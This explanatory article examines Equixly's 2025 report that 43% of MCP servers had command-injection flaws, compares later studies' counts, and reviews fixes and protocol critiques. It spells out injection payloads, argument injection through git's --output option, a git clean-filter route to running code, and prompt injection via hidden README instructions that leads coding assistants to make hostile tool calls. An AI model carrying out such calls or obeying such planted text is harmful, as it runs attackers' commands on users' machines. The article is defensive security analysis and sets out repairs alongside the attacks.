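# Equixly's March 2025 report of command-injection flaws in MCP servers

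## What Equixly reported and how command injection works in an MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and by July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits. Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025), a blog post of 29 March 2025, reported that 43% of the MCP servers the company had tested contained command-injection flaws. Such a flaw lets text that a program should treat as data run as a command on the computer running the program. The post was short and gave little detail, but the 43% figure became one of the most repeated statistics about the security of AI agents' tools.

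### How MCP connects a model to a tool

A language model on its own only produces text, so other software has to act on that text to read a file or query a database. Before MCP, developers tended to write new connecting code for each application and each service. MCP gives applications and services a common message format. The AI application, such as Claude Desktop or a coding assistant, is the host. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and the host runs a separate client to connect to each server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it creates one client for the server of the error-tracking company Sentry and another for a server that gives access to local files.

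In MCP, "server" describes a program's role, and the program can run locally or remotely. A local server runs on the user's own computer. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives to every process. A remote server runs elsewhere, and clients, often many at once, reach it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Sentry's server is remote and the file server is local. The difference matters for security because a local server normally has all the permissions of the person who started the host, including access to their documents and saved keys. A remote server has whatever access its operator gave it, and outsiders can send it requests unless something blocks them.

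A tool is a function that the server offers to run. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema for its arguments and their types. The host shows these to the model, which can call a tool by generating its name and a value for each argument. The client sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the function, and the host adds the result to the model's input. In the documentation's example, the tool is `weather_current`, with "San Francisco" as the location and "imperial" as the units.

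The schema lets a server reject a call that lacks a location, but it doesn't stop a location that contains dangerous text, because it only requires the location to be text. The Model Context Protocol specification for tools says servers must validate all their inputs. Which inputs are dangerous depends on what a particular server does with them, so each server's developer has to write the necessary checks.

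### Equixly and its post

Equixly is a company in Verona that sells automated security testing for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. According to EU Startups (2025), the brothers Mattia and Alessio Dalla Piazza founded it in 2022, and it raised €10 million in December 2025 to expand. Alessio Dalla Piazza, the chief technology officer, wrote the post. His biography there credits him with finding previously unknown flaws in Skype, VMware, Safari and Docker, so he is presumably qualified to identify command injection. He also had a commercial reason to call attention to the problem, because MCP servers are similar to APIs and a firm that tests APIs stands to gain customers when companies start to worry about MCP servers. This interest doesn't suggest that the findings are false, but it is a reason to want the data behind them.

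Dalla Piazza wrote that over the previous month Equixly had assessed "some of the most popular MCP server implementations". He gave figures of 43% for command injection, 30% for server-side request forgery (SSRF), 22% for path traversal and 5% for other problems. SSRF lets a caller make the server fetch addresses it should not, such as ones inside a company's network, and path traversal lets a caller reach files outside the folder the program was meant to use. He did not state how many servers Equixly had tested, which ones or by what method, so it is unclear what the percentages mean. He also broke down how developers had reacted to Equixly's reports, and he criticised the protocol's design.

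Equixly's report offers thin technical evidence and shows code only as images. One image shows an MCP server for IDA, a program for taking apart compiled software, with a flaw that allows remote code execution (an attacker can run code on the machine from a distance). Another shows code from a server that Dalla Piazza called popular but did not name. He explained that an attacker could put shell metacharacters (characters with a special meaning to the program that runs commands) into the values of `notification_info`, a dictionary, or set of named values. The report also includes a simple exploit that tries all of a server's tools for command injection. A well-known one-line version of the notification flaw is another writer's simplification, not Equixly's.

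In the post's background section, Dalla Piazza wrongly described MCP as following the conventions of REST, a common style of web API, and supporting WebSocket, a technique for keeping a two-way connection open. The Model Context Protocol transport specification from about that time includes neither. Its messages use the JSON-RPC format and travel over standard input and output or over HTTP, with a one-way stream for the server's replies. This error doesn't affect the explanation of command injection, which happens after the message arrives, but it suggests that nobody checked the post very closely against the specification.

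### From an argument to a command

Operating systems come with a shell, a program that reads a line of text and runs it as commands. People type these lines themselves, but programmers can also have a program send them to the shell, as a shortcut for tasks such as showing a notification or comparing two versions of a file. Shells give some characters a special meaning. On Linux and macOS, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next, and `$(...)` runs the command inside the parentheses and is replaced by its output. Command injection requires a shell to read a line that includes text from someone the programmer should not trust.

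Consider a made-up MCP server with a tool that shows desktop notifications. It has one argument, `message`, and its author has written it in Python:

```python
def send_notification(message):
    subprocess.run(f'notify-send "{message}"', shell=True)
```

The program `notify-send` puts a small pop-up on a Linux desktop. The code inserts the message between two quotation marks, and `shell=True` makes Python give the finished line to the shell. If the model calls the tool with the message `Build finished`, the shell receives this:

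```
notify-send "Build finished"
```

That works as the author intended. Now suppose the message is `Build finished"; touch /tmp/injected #`. The code inserts it in exactly the same way, and the shell receives a different line:

```
notify-send "Build finished"; touch /tmp/injected #"
```

The quotation mark inside the message closes the one the programmer opened, so the shell takes `Build finished` as the whole notification. The semicolon ends that command. The shell then runs `touch /tmp/injected`, which creates an empty file, and the `#` makes it ignore the rest of the line, including the leftover quotation mark. The user sees an ordinary pop-up. An empty file does no harm, but an attacker could use the same method to run any command with the server's permissions, such as one that downloads and starts a program or sends the user's keys to another computer.

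Removing quotation marks and semicolons from the message does not fix this flaw. The message `$(touch /tmp/injected)` contains neither, but it still creates the file because the shell runs `$(...)` even inside double quotation marks. A very similar case occurred in June 2025 in git-mcp-server, a real MCP server by the developer cyanheads. It lets a model work with git, the program that most programmers use to record changes to their code. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* (2025) traces the flaw to unchecked arguments in a call to `child_process.exec`, a function of the JavaScript platform Node.js that starts a shell. In the demonstration that GitHub (2025) published, the name of a new branch was `$(id>/tmp/TEST2)`. The shell ran `id`, which reports the current user, and saved the result in a file. This left the branch name empty, so git refused to create the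 repository and the tool returned an error. The injected command had already run by then, so a failed tool call does not show that an attack failed.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a habit among developers of MCP servers of inserting values generated by a language model, with little or no checking, into calls such as Python's `os.system`, which starts a shell. Web applications have had the same flaw for decades. MCP adds many small programs whose purpose is to turn a model's text into actions on a computer.

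### Who can supply the hostile argument

Dalla Piazza observed that "MCP servers can be called by anyone, not just LLMs", which is probably the most useful remark in the post. Nothing in a `tools/call` message proves that a model wrote it. Anyone who can reach a remote server over the network can write the message by hand, and if the server does not require a login, the attack needs no AI. A developer who assumes that only a well-behaved model will connect may see no need to check what arrives. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from the makers of the security-testing program Burp Suite, is based on the same point, that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them.

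For local servers "anyone" is too strong. When a host starts a server and talks to it over standard input and output, a stranger on the internet has no channel to it, and an attacker who has taken control of the host can already run commands as the user. Some servers on a user's own machine do listen over HTTP, however, and those are more exposed than they look. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, include in their collection a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript kit, CVE-2025-66414, that let a malicious web page send requests to such a server through the visitor's browser. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.)

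An attacker may also be an ordinary user of the AI application. For example, a company might connect its website's support chatbot to an MCP server on its own machines. A customer cannot contact the server directly, but can ask the chatbot to send a notification with a particular wording, and the model may well copy that wording exactly into the argument. If the wording contains an injected command, the command then runs on the company's machine. This attack is pointless with a local server, since users can already run commands on their own computers.

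Command injection in a local server is a concern because attackers can reach the server through prompt injection, even when they cannot contact it directly. An attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a software project's README file. When a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the project, the assistant reads the file, treats the attacker's text as part of its task, and calls the notification tool with the hostile message. The attack requires no unusual input from the user and no direct access to the user's computer.

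The host may still give the user a chance to stop the call. The tools specification recommends that hosts show users the arguments of a tool call and let them refuse it, but doesn't require this. Many users find the confirmations tiresome and switch them off, and the steps in GitHub's demonstration let readers with "Auto-Run mode" on skip the approval step. A user who does look at the request has to notice the odd text at the end of an otherwise plausible message.

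### Repairs

The main repair is to leave the shell out. Most programming languages can start another program directly and pass it a list of separate arguments:

```python
subprocess.run(["notify-send", message])
```

Here no shell reads the message, so semicolons and quotation marks are ordinary characters. The pop-up shows the hostile message from the earlier example in full, and no file appears in `/tmp`. The GitHub advisory recommends the equivalent change for Node.js, from `exec` to `execFile`. Python can also escape text so that a shell treats it as literal text, but removing the shell is more reliable because the escaping rules differ between Unix shells and Windows and are easy to get wrong.

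Often the server does not need to start another program either. On a Linux desktop, for example, a library can send a notification over the internal messaging system without using a command line. He and colleagues similarly recommend using library functions or starting programs without a shell. They also recommend allowlists, which are lists of the only values a server will accept. An allowlist suits an argument with few sensible values, such as a notification's urgency (low, normal or critical), but it cannot do much to protect the message itself, which has to be free text.

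Passing arguments as a list still leaves one gap. Command-line options usually begin with a dash, so a program can treat a message that begins with a dash as an option. With the repaired code above, a notification that reads `--help` never appears, because `notify-send` prints its instructions instead. Security specialists call this argument injection. It hardly matters with `notify-send`, but it can do real damage with a program whose options can write files. Many programs accept a bare double dash as a sign that no more options follow, so `["notify-send", "--", message]` closes the gap in this case.

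### The flaw in Anthropic's own git server

Anthropic maintains an MCP server for git under the name mcp-server-git, as one of a set of reference servers that other developers can learn from. Its `git_diff` tool shows how a project's files differ from some other version, and its `target` argument should name that version. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reproduces the line that did the work:

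```python
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The call goes through GitPython, a library that by default starts git directly with a list of arguments. No shell was involved, so a semicolon in `target` would have achieved nothing. But the server did not check whether `target` began with a dash, and `git diff` has an option, `--output`, that writes the comparison to a file. Cyata, which sells software for controlling AI agents, gave the example of passing `--output=/home/user/.bashrc` as the target. Git then overwrites the file that sets up the user's shell, usually leaving it empty because there are no differences to report. A README with hidden instructions could have led a coding assistant to make that call.

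MITRE (2025), the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, lists this flaw as CVE-2025-68144. The official entry classes it as argument injection and rates it Medium, at 6.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) gives it a score of 7.1, or High, under an older version of the same scoring system. He and colleagues call the flaw Critical and present it as shell injection, with an example in which a semicolon and a download command follow `--output=`. Presenting it as shell injection looks like a mistake, because without a shell, git would treat the semicolon and everything after it as part of a file name.

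Cyata did manage to run code by a different route. The server's `git_init` tool would create a repository in any folder, a separate flaw listed as CVE-2025-68143. If the assistant could also write files, as most coding assistants can, an attacker could have it edit the new repository's settings to define a "clean filter", a shell command that git runs on files when someone prepares them for saving. A call to the `git_add` tool then ran the command. Git itself started the shell, so a server's author has to know what the programs behind the tools can do.

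Cyata reported the `git_diff` problem to Anthropic on 6 July 2025. Anthropic accepted the report on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. The fixed server rejects any target that begins with a dash, then uses git to check that the value matches a real version in the repository before it runs the command.

Users needed version 2025.12.18 to get the fix, although the CVE record names 2025.12.17. That record was written before the release and includes advice to update "when it is released". piwheels' *mcp-server-git* lists no release between 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18. GitLab's advisory, updated on 20 December, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026) both give 2025.12.18.

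Another git server has since had the same gap. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes three tools, `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, that did not check for a leading dash, so `--output=` could again write files outside the repository. The name and version number match an entry in releasealert.dev's *cyanheads/git-mcp-server*, so this is very probably the project that had the shell injection in June 2025.

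## What the 43% figure measures and how it compares with later counts

Equixly's post omits the number, names and versions of the servers, as well as the test method. Dalla Piazza also gave no rule for choosing among popular servers and no criterion for a confirmed flaw. The exploit in the post suggests at least some live testing, but Equixly may also have read the servers' code. The post has no CVE numbers, so readers cannot look up the individual flaws and check them.

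The missing criterion could change the figures a lot, because some MCP servers are designed to run commands. A tool called `run_command` will run whatever text it receives, and testers might disagree about whether that is command injection or the tool's normal job. The same ambiguity affects the SSRF figure. Dalla Piazza wrote that 30% of the servers "permitted unrestricted URL fetching", which is true of any tool meant to fetch arbitrary web pages. If Equixly counted tools like these, its percentages would be higher than those of a tester who left them out.

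### Share of servers or share of findings

Dalla Piazza writes that 43% of "tested implementations", meaning servers, contained command-injection flaws. But his four figures appear under the heading "Vulnerability Distribution" and add up to exactly 100 (43, 30, 22 and 5), as they would if he had sorted all the flaws by type. In that case, 43% would be the share of flaws that were command injection, and the number of servers with such a flaw could not be worked out from it.

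The percentages of servers with each kind of flaw need not add up to 100, because one server can have several kinds and another can have none. Their sum is the average number of kinds per server, so a sum of 100% means an average of exactly one. This would happen if every server had exactly one kind of flaw, which is hard to believe of a real sample. It would also happen if the servers with several kinds balanced those with none, for example if 10 servers had two kinds, 10 had none and the rest had one. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence. If the sum were equally likely to be any whole number from 70 to 130, the chance of 100 would be about 1 in 60.

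Later studies show both patterns. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers on the public internet and measured the share with each kind of weakness. Those shares add up to about 158% because many servers had more than one kind. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, sorted 53 reported flaws into types, and the shares for those types add up to 100% apart from rounding.

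Equixly's numbers look more like the second kind, so the 43% is probably better read as a share of findings. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it goes against the plain wording of the post.

### How large the sample could have been

If all four percentages share one denominator and Equixly rounded them to whole numbers, the smallest total that fits is 37, divided into 16, 11, 8 and 2. Among smaller totals, only 19 to 22 can produce 5%, and none of those can also produce both 43% and 30%. The next total that fits is 60 (26, 18, 13 and 3), and many larger totals also fit, so 37 is only a minimum. If the percentages do not share a denominator, perhaps because Equixly did not test every server for every flaw, 43% could be as few as 3 servers out of 7.

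If the 43% is a share of findings, 37 would be the number of flaws, and the number of servers would still be unknown. For example, 16 command-injection flaws in 16 different servers would mean that 40% of servers were affected if Equixly tested 40, but only 16% if it tested 100. The share would be lower still if some servers had more than one of these flaws.

If the 43% is a share of servers, 37 servers would be a small sample. Even if Equixly had picked them at random, 16 out of 37 would be consistent with a true share of about 29% to 59% (a 95% interval by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples). For 3 out of 7, the range is about 16% to 75%.

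### Popular servers and servers in general

Equixly did not pick its servers at random, and few MCP servers are popular. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. The median server had one star on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, and 7,156 had none.

A sample of popular servers may overstate or understate how common flaws are among all servers. In Kraishan's data, 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers had an alert for a serious weakness, compared with 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth. The tenths in between followed no steady trend. Among servers of similar size and age, those with more stars had fewer serious alerts, but popular servers tend to have more code, and servers with more code had more alerts. Most of these alerts were for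 accepting network connections too freely, so they are poor evidence about command injection.

Most people presumably install well-known servers, so a sample of popular servers may describe an ordinary user's risk better than a census in which half the entries have no stars. But it can't support a claim about 43% of all MCP servers.

A bigger problem with reading the 43% as a share of servers is that a server that never runs commands cannot have command injection. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) found calls that run commands in 31% of the Python repositories it examined and 33% of the JavaScript ones. If the servers of March 2025 were similar, fewer than 43% of them could have had the flaw. For the figure to be a share of servers, Equixly's sample would have had to contain an unusual number that run commands, such as tools for programmers. That's plausible for the early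 months of MCP, when programmers were its main users, but nobody can check it without the list of servers.

### Later counts by type of flaw

Shi and colleagues collected flaws publicly reported by February 2026. They searched the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE entries, and kept 35 of the 116 results. They added 18 flaws from bug reports on 100 popular MCP projects. Of these 53 flaws, found in 45 servers, 27 (51%) were command injection.

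He and colleagues searched CVE records for the same period and started with a similar number, 119, but kept only 24. Seven of these, or 29%, were command injection. Their selection was stricter but covered more kinds of software, with 11 of the flaws in servers and the rest in clients and programming kits. The set is so small that relabelling one flaw changes the share by about four percentage points. He and colleagues classed four more flaws as remote code execution, a category that can overlap with command injection, and including them would raise the share to 46%. One of the seven is the `git_diff` flaw in Anthropic's git server, where hostile values reached git as command-line options. Another count could class it separately, as argument injection.

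Equixly's 43% falls between 29% and 51%, so it would be ordinary as a share of findings. This only weakly supports that reading, because public catalogues are not a fair sample of flaws. Researchers look hard for command injection, which can give an attacker control of a computer, and have less reason to report minor problems.

Ananto and colleagues found a very different mix of flaws because they tested for many kinds of weakness. Of the 253 flaws they confirmed, only 3 were command injection. In the largest group, 115 flaws, tools returned hostile text without making it safe to display. Another 58 let a caller insert false lines into a log. Few testers looking mainly for ways to take over a machine would have counted these.

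The results still differ when the minor types are left out. Among command injection, SSRF and path traversal flaws alone, command injection makes up 69% of Shi and colleagues' set, 45% of Equixly's (taking its percentages as shares of findings) and 4% of those that Ananto and colleagues confirmed. There appears to be no standard mix of MCP flaws to check Equixly's figure against.

### Later counts of servers

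Padilla's test most resembles an outsider's attack. In July 2026 Padilla sent hostile arguments to 414 servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and 38 (9%) showed signs of command injection. That category also includes SQL injection, in which the hostile text ends up in a database query. Some of the evidence was weak, because a reply that contained the hostile text could count as a sign, and a harmless tool might repeat its input in an error message. Padilla describes such counts as estimates and verified 68 flaws of all types by hand.

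Padilla's sample excludes local servers, which may be the majority. Command injection is also an incomplete measure of danger, because an attacker would not need a flaw if a server offered a tool for running shell commands without a login. Padilla counted 687 such tools across a wider set of 640 servers.

Kraishan's scanner searched source code for suspicious patterns and raised alerts for command or code injection in 152 of the 14,353 servers, or 1.06%. Kraishan then checked 42 of these alerts by hand and judged 7 to be real. Applying that proportion to the 152 servers gives about 25 servers with real flaws, or 0.18% of all those scanned.

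The corrected figure is a lower bound because it excludes false alarms but doesn't add flaws the scanner missed, and the scanner read at most 40 files from each repository. Kraishan found no command injection in a sample of 120 files without alerts, but a sample that small doesn't rule out the possibility that 3% of such files have the flaw. Kraishan also labeled the alerts alone and rejected any that were unclear.

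An earlier count also used static analysis, which examines code without running it. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries in June and July 2025, about three months after Equixly's post. They identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws of any kind, including command, code and SQL injection. They checked 41 of the flagged servers and confirmed flaws in 37.

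Li and Gao did not analyse the code of all 67,057 listings, so 833 divided by 67,057 (1.2%) is not a reliable overall rate. The 833 come from four of the six registries, where some links led to deleted projects or to servers without tools, and some servers appeared more than once. Li and Gao give rates of 1.2% to 4.4% for individual registries, calculated from totals that add up to 31,058, which would make the overall rate 2.7%. That rate is also uncertain, because they describe the totals as numbers of extracted tools but use them as numbers of servers.

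Another static study, by Hasan and colleagues (2025), covered 1,899 open-source servers and, according to Kraishan, found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. That figure also covers many types of flaw, so the share with command injection can be no higher than 7.2%.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) set a much higher standard of proof. Its system traced how a tool's arguments could reach a dangerous function, then wrote and revised prompts until an AI agent called the tool and the attack had a visible effect. Across 39,884 repositories, the system confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers when the paper was written. The total covers command injection, SSRF and path traversal. If each flaw was in a different repository, 0.27% of the repositories had a confirmed flaw.

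This figure is also a lower bound. In a separate test on 130 servers with known flaws, the system missed 10, or 7.7%. Its true miss rate is probably higher, because it had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers.

Ananto and colleagues also ran the servers, but sent hostile arguments directly to the tools instead of persuading a model to do so. They confirmed flaws in 118 of 273 servers. This is also 43%, but the match with Equixly's figure is a coincidence because the 118 servers include every type of flaw. They found command injection in at most 3 servers, about 1%. Their method could have missed some cases, because many tools would not work without an account on an outside service, and the most direct way of observing a dangerous call worked only for Python servers.

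| Study | Sample | Method | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equixly | Unstated number of popular servers, early 2025 | Not stated | Servers, according to the text; possibly findings | 43% command injection |
| Shi and colleagues | 53 reported flaws in 45 servers, to February 2026 | Review of public reports | Findings | 27 command injection (51%) |
| He and colleagues | 24 CVEs in servers, clients and kits, to February 2026 | Review of CVE records | Findings | 7 command injection (29%) |
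| Padilla | 414 internet-facing servers, July 2026 | Live tests | Servers with signs of command or SQL injection | 38 (9%) |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry, August 2026 | Pattern scan with a hand-checked sample | Servers with command or code injection | 152 (1.06%), or 0.18% after correction |
| Li and Gao | Listings in four registries, mid-2025 | Static analysis | Servers with any exploitable code flaw | 833 (share uncertain) |
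| Hasan and colleagues, cited by Kraishan | 1,899 open-source servers | Static analysis | Servers with any general vulnerability | 7.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Static analysis, then working attacks through an agent | Flaws of three types | 106 |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that could run in the test setup | Hostile inputs, then hand checks | Flaws of all types | 253 in 118 servers; 3 command injection |

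None of the later studies found command injection in close to 43% of servers. The highest share is Padilla's 9%, which includes some SQL injection. Part of the gap could be real improvement, since developers had more than a year to fix their servers and all but one of the dated samples are from 2026. But the exception, Li and Gao's sample from mid-2025, also has rates below 10%, even for all exploitable code flaws combined.

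### Why the results differ so much

A call to a function that runs commands can allow command injection only if outside text reaches it. A server that always runs the fixed command `git status`, for example, makes such a call harmlessly. Roughly a third of the repositories that Ananto and colleagues examined contain calls to functions that run commands, while about 1% of the servers they tested had a confirmed command injection.

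A scanner's alert is somewhat stronger evidence, but its value depends on the scanner. To tell whether an argument can reach a shell unchecked, a scanner must trace it through the program, which simple pattern matching does badly. Five out of six of Kraishan's command-injection alerts were wrong for this kind of reason, but 39 out of 42 alerts about dependencies without a fixed version were right, because a scanner can detect that problem from a single line.

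Raw alert counts can therefore be very high. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran several code-checking tools on 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each, and 191 of them (86%) had at least one alert. The most common type was missing authorization. The 86% figure shows how much there is to review and is not comparable to a count of working attacks.

Different systems give different counts even for the same servers. Ananto and colleagues ran five other systems on their 273 servers. CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, flagged 95 of them. A scanner from Cisco flagged 46, partly because it responds to words in a tool's description that suggest a powerful function. A language model that reviewed the tools flagged 119. VIPER-MCP flagged 48 after its first stage but produced working attacks on only 11.

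Counts also differ for poisoned tool descriptions, which hide instructions to the model. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Hasan and colleagues found them in 5.5% of the servers they studied. Kraishan's scanner raised no alerts for them in 14,353 servers.

Working attacks are better evidence, but testers still have to decide what counts as a flaw. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are designed to run commands. When Ananto and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP, however, four of its 11 confirmed attacks were on tools meant to run code or commands supplied by the caller. In one case, the agent instructed a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP counted this as an attack. Ananto and colleagues had run the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because the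 tool is meant to run scripts. Equixly would have had to make the same decision about any such tool in its sample.

The count also depends on whether a study attacks servers directly or through an AI agent. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a git tool placed a file path between double quotation marks in a shell command. The flaw was simple, but the agent kept making the hostile path harmless by escaping its quotation marks, and their system needed eight rounds of revised prompts to produce a visible effect. An attacker sending messages straight to the server would not have had this difficulty, so a study that attacks only through an agent can miss flaws that a direct test would find. Equixly's exploit suggests that it tested servers directly, in which case it would have found more flaws than a test through an agent. This alone could hardly explain the difference between 43% and Padilla's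 9%, though, because Padilla also tested servers directly.

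## How maintainers, the protocol's authors and developers responded

Equixly told the development teams about the flaws. According to Equixly, 30% of the teams acknowledged the problem and released fixes, 45% called the risk "theoretical" or "acceptable", and 25% did not reply. Dalla Piazza found these responses more worrying than the flaws. He compared the teams in the second group to someone who gives a monkey a gun and then says the monkey isn't to blame.

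He named no team and gave no count, so nobody can check his account against theirs. If the percentages share one denominator, producing them takes at least 20 teams, split 6, 9 and 5. But all three are multiples of five, so they could be rough estimates. The 45% also combines two different answers. A developer who calls a risk theoretical doubts that an attack could happen, while one who calls it acceptable may agree that it could and still think the tool is working as intended.

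Equixly did its testing in the month before the post, so the teams had a few weeks at most to respond. Not replying in that time is weak evidence of neglect, and some of the 25% who had not replied may have done so later. The 30% who had already released fixes were fairly quick.

### What public records show about repairs

Of Shi and colleagues' 53 publicly reported flaws, 77% received some kind of repair, compared with Equixly's 30%. Maintainers gave 33 flaws (62.3%) high-priority mitigation and 8 (15.1%) low-priority mitigation. They replied to 9 reports (17.0%) without mitigating the flaw and did not respond to 3 (5.7%).

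Public records probably overstate how often maintainers act. On GitHub, a project's maintainers publish its security advisories, usually after accepting a report, and a private report that they dismiss may leave no public trace. Shi and colleagues found 25 advisories, which overlapped with their CVE records. If 20 teams behaved as Equixly described, 6 would fix their flaws and 14 would not. If all 6 fixed flaws but only 2 of the unfixed ones became public, the public record would show repairs for 75% of flaws, close to the figure from Shi and colleagues, although only 30% of the teams had acted. Some researchers publish a flaw because its maintainer has ignored them, which can bias the record the other way.

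Fixes took 37.3 days on average, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Shi and colleagues count from the first public report, which can leave out a long wait after a private report. Anthropic, for example, took more than five months to fix the `git_diff` flaw after Cyata reported it privately, but hardly any of that time would be counted.

Of the 41 repairs, 4 (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. Shi and colleagues describe an incomplete repair to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages and other files to Markdown. It had an SSRF flaw, so a contributor made it reject private network addresses and anything other than ordinary web links. A user then pointed out that the new check, which came from another project, had the same known gaps as that project.

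The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code across 3.3 files, far more than the one line needed to replace a shell call. A few large changes may have raised the average, and some of the changed lines may have been unrelated to security. Still, a volunteer who expects that much work has a reason to hope the risk is theoretical.

### When the risk is real

A team could reasonably call a flaw "theoretical" or "acceptable" if it gave an attacker nothing new. This is usually true of a command-running tool on a local server, because anyone who can choose the tool's argument can already write the whole command. Such a tool is still dangerous if the model has been reading a hostile web page, but checking its input for semicolons would not help. The user needs an approval step or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Shi and colleagues classed only 5.0% of 1,856 tools from popular servers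 as running terminal commands.

Command injection in a local notification server is more serious if the model that calls the server also reads text from strangers. Someone who writes a README file normally can't run programs on a reader's computer, but command injection can make that possible. Stanley makes this point in *MCP security isn't inevitable* about Cyata's attack on Anthropic's git server, in which the attacker only had to control something the agent would read. The assistant may already have a tool for running commands, but many users would require approval for that tool and let notifications through automatically, so an injection in the notification tool would bypass the approval.

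The attack works only if the model passes on the hostile text. Shi and colleagues tested 792 attack prompts based on real flaws with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With no defence, 63.9% of the cases succeeded at least once. The prompts came from the user's side of the conversation and were often worded to get past the model's safety training, so the result may not apply to instructions hidden in a file. It also may not apply to newer models. Still, it shows that a model cannot be relied on to filter arguments. When Shi and colleagues added specific warnings to the tool descriptions and had the model reconsider each call, only one case succeeded.

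Those warnings don't protect a remote server that is open to strangers, because attackers can call it directly without a model. Dismissing the flaw as "theoretical" is hardest to defend in this case, since someone who should only be able to send a notification can run programs on the operator's machine. The exception is a server that already offers strangers a tool for running commands.

### The debate on Hacker News

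Developers argued about a similar question in April 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They were discussing *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an article about several attacks on MCP. A commenter called anaisbetts objected that "None of these involve crossing a privilege boundary", meaning that the attackers gained no access they didn't already have. A malicious local server, for example, can read the user's SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers) without tricking an AI. On this view, MCP servers are no worse than the packages and editor extensions that programmers install every day.

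Another commenter, jstanley, replied with the example of a user who installs a weather tool from an unknown company and separately gives the assistant access to an SSH key. The company can then use its tool's description to get the assistant to hand over the key. The commenter hinkley called this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them. wanderingbort added that the malicious server in the original scenario ran remotely, so it could not read the user's files directly.

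The objection is sound for malicious local servers, which were one of the thread's topics. It doesn't hold for most command injection, where the server isn't malicious and the attacker is someone else, such as a person who wrote a web page. That person gets the user's permissions only through the flaw.

The commenter TeMPOraL raised a more difficult objection, that the weaknesses people complained about were also MCP's main features. TeMPOraL challenged critics to design something equally useful without constant confirmations or a company acting as gatekeeper. The challenge is fair for prompt injection, because an assistant often has to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a README. But a notification server can stop using a shell without losing any useful function.

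### The post's criticisms of the protocol

Dalla Piazza also blamed MCP's design for weaknesses that he thought developers of individual servers could not easily fix. Three days before his post, the project had issued a revision, dated 26 March 2025, that replaced some of the rules he criticised. The previous revision was dated 5 November 2024.

Dalla Piazza wrote that the specification "mandates session identifiers in URLs". A session identifier links a client's separate messages, and putting one in a web address is risky because addresses end up in logs, where someone could copy the identifier and take over the session. However, the November 2024 Model Context Protocol transport specification required the server to give the client an address for its messages but did not prescribe what the address should contain. Servers did need some way to match messages to connections, and Glama's *MCP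 SSE Transport* shows that MCP's official TypeScript kit gave each connection a session identifier. Dalla Piazza probably mistook a common practice for a requirement.

The March transport specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), made session identifiers optional and put them in a header, a part of a web request separate from the address. It also let servers keep the old transport for older clients, so session identifiers could still appear in addresses for a while.

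Dalla Piazza's complaint about weak authentication guidance was fair for the older revision. The Model Context Protocol (2024) overview stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". In March the Model Context Protocol project added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving an application limited access through a token. Under the new authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients had to send the token in a header with every request and never in a URL's query string. But authorization remained optional, so he was still right that MCP had "no authentication by default".

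He was also right that neither revision required message signing, which lets a recipient detect changes to a message. This is less serious than it sounds, because HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, protects messages between a client and a remote server, and someone who can alter a local server's messages probably controls the computer already. Signing is more useful when messages pass through other programs.

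None of these changes would stop command injection by itself, because a hostile argument can arrive from a logged-in user in a correctly signed message with no session identifier in the address. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024) already required servers to validate inputs. A server with command injection was breaking that rule, so the injection flaws in Equixly's 43% were mistakes in individual servers more than faults in the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2024) had also warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and made hosts responsible for getting the user's consent before running one.

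### Later rules and government guidance

The November 2025 revision kept the requirement to validate inputs. Its tools page, Model Context Protocol (2025), also recommends that clients pass validation errors back to the model so that it can correct an input, such as a badly formatted date, and try again. This helps with accidental errors rather than attacks.

Model Context Protocol's separate security guidance, *Security Best Practices* (June 2025), covers a confused deputy problem in proxy servers, which pass requests on to other services. That problem concerns permissions and is separate from command injection.

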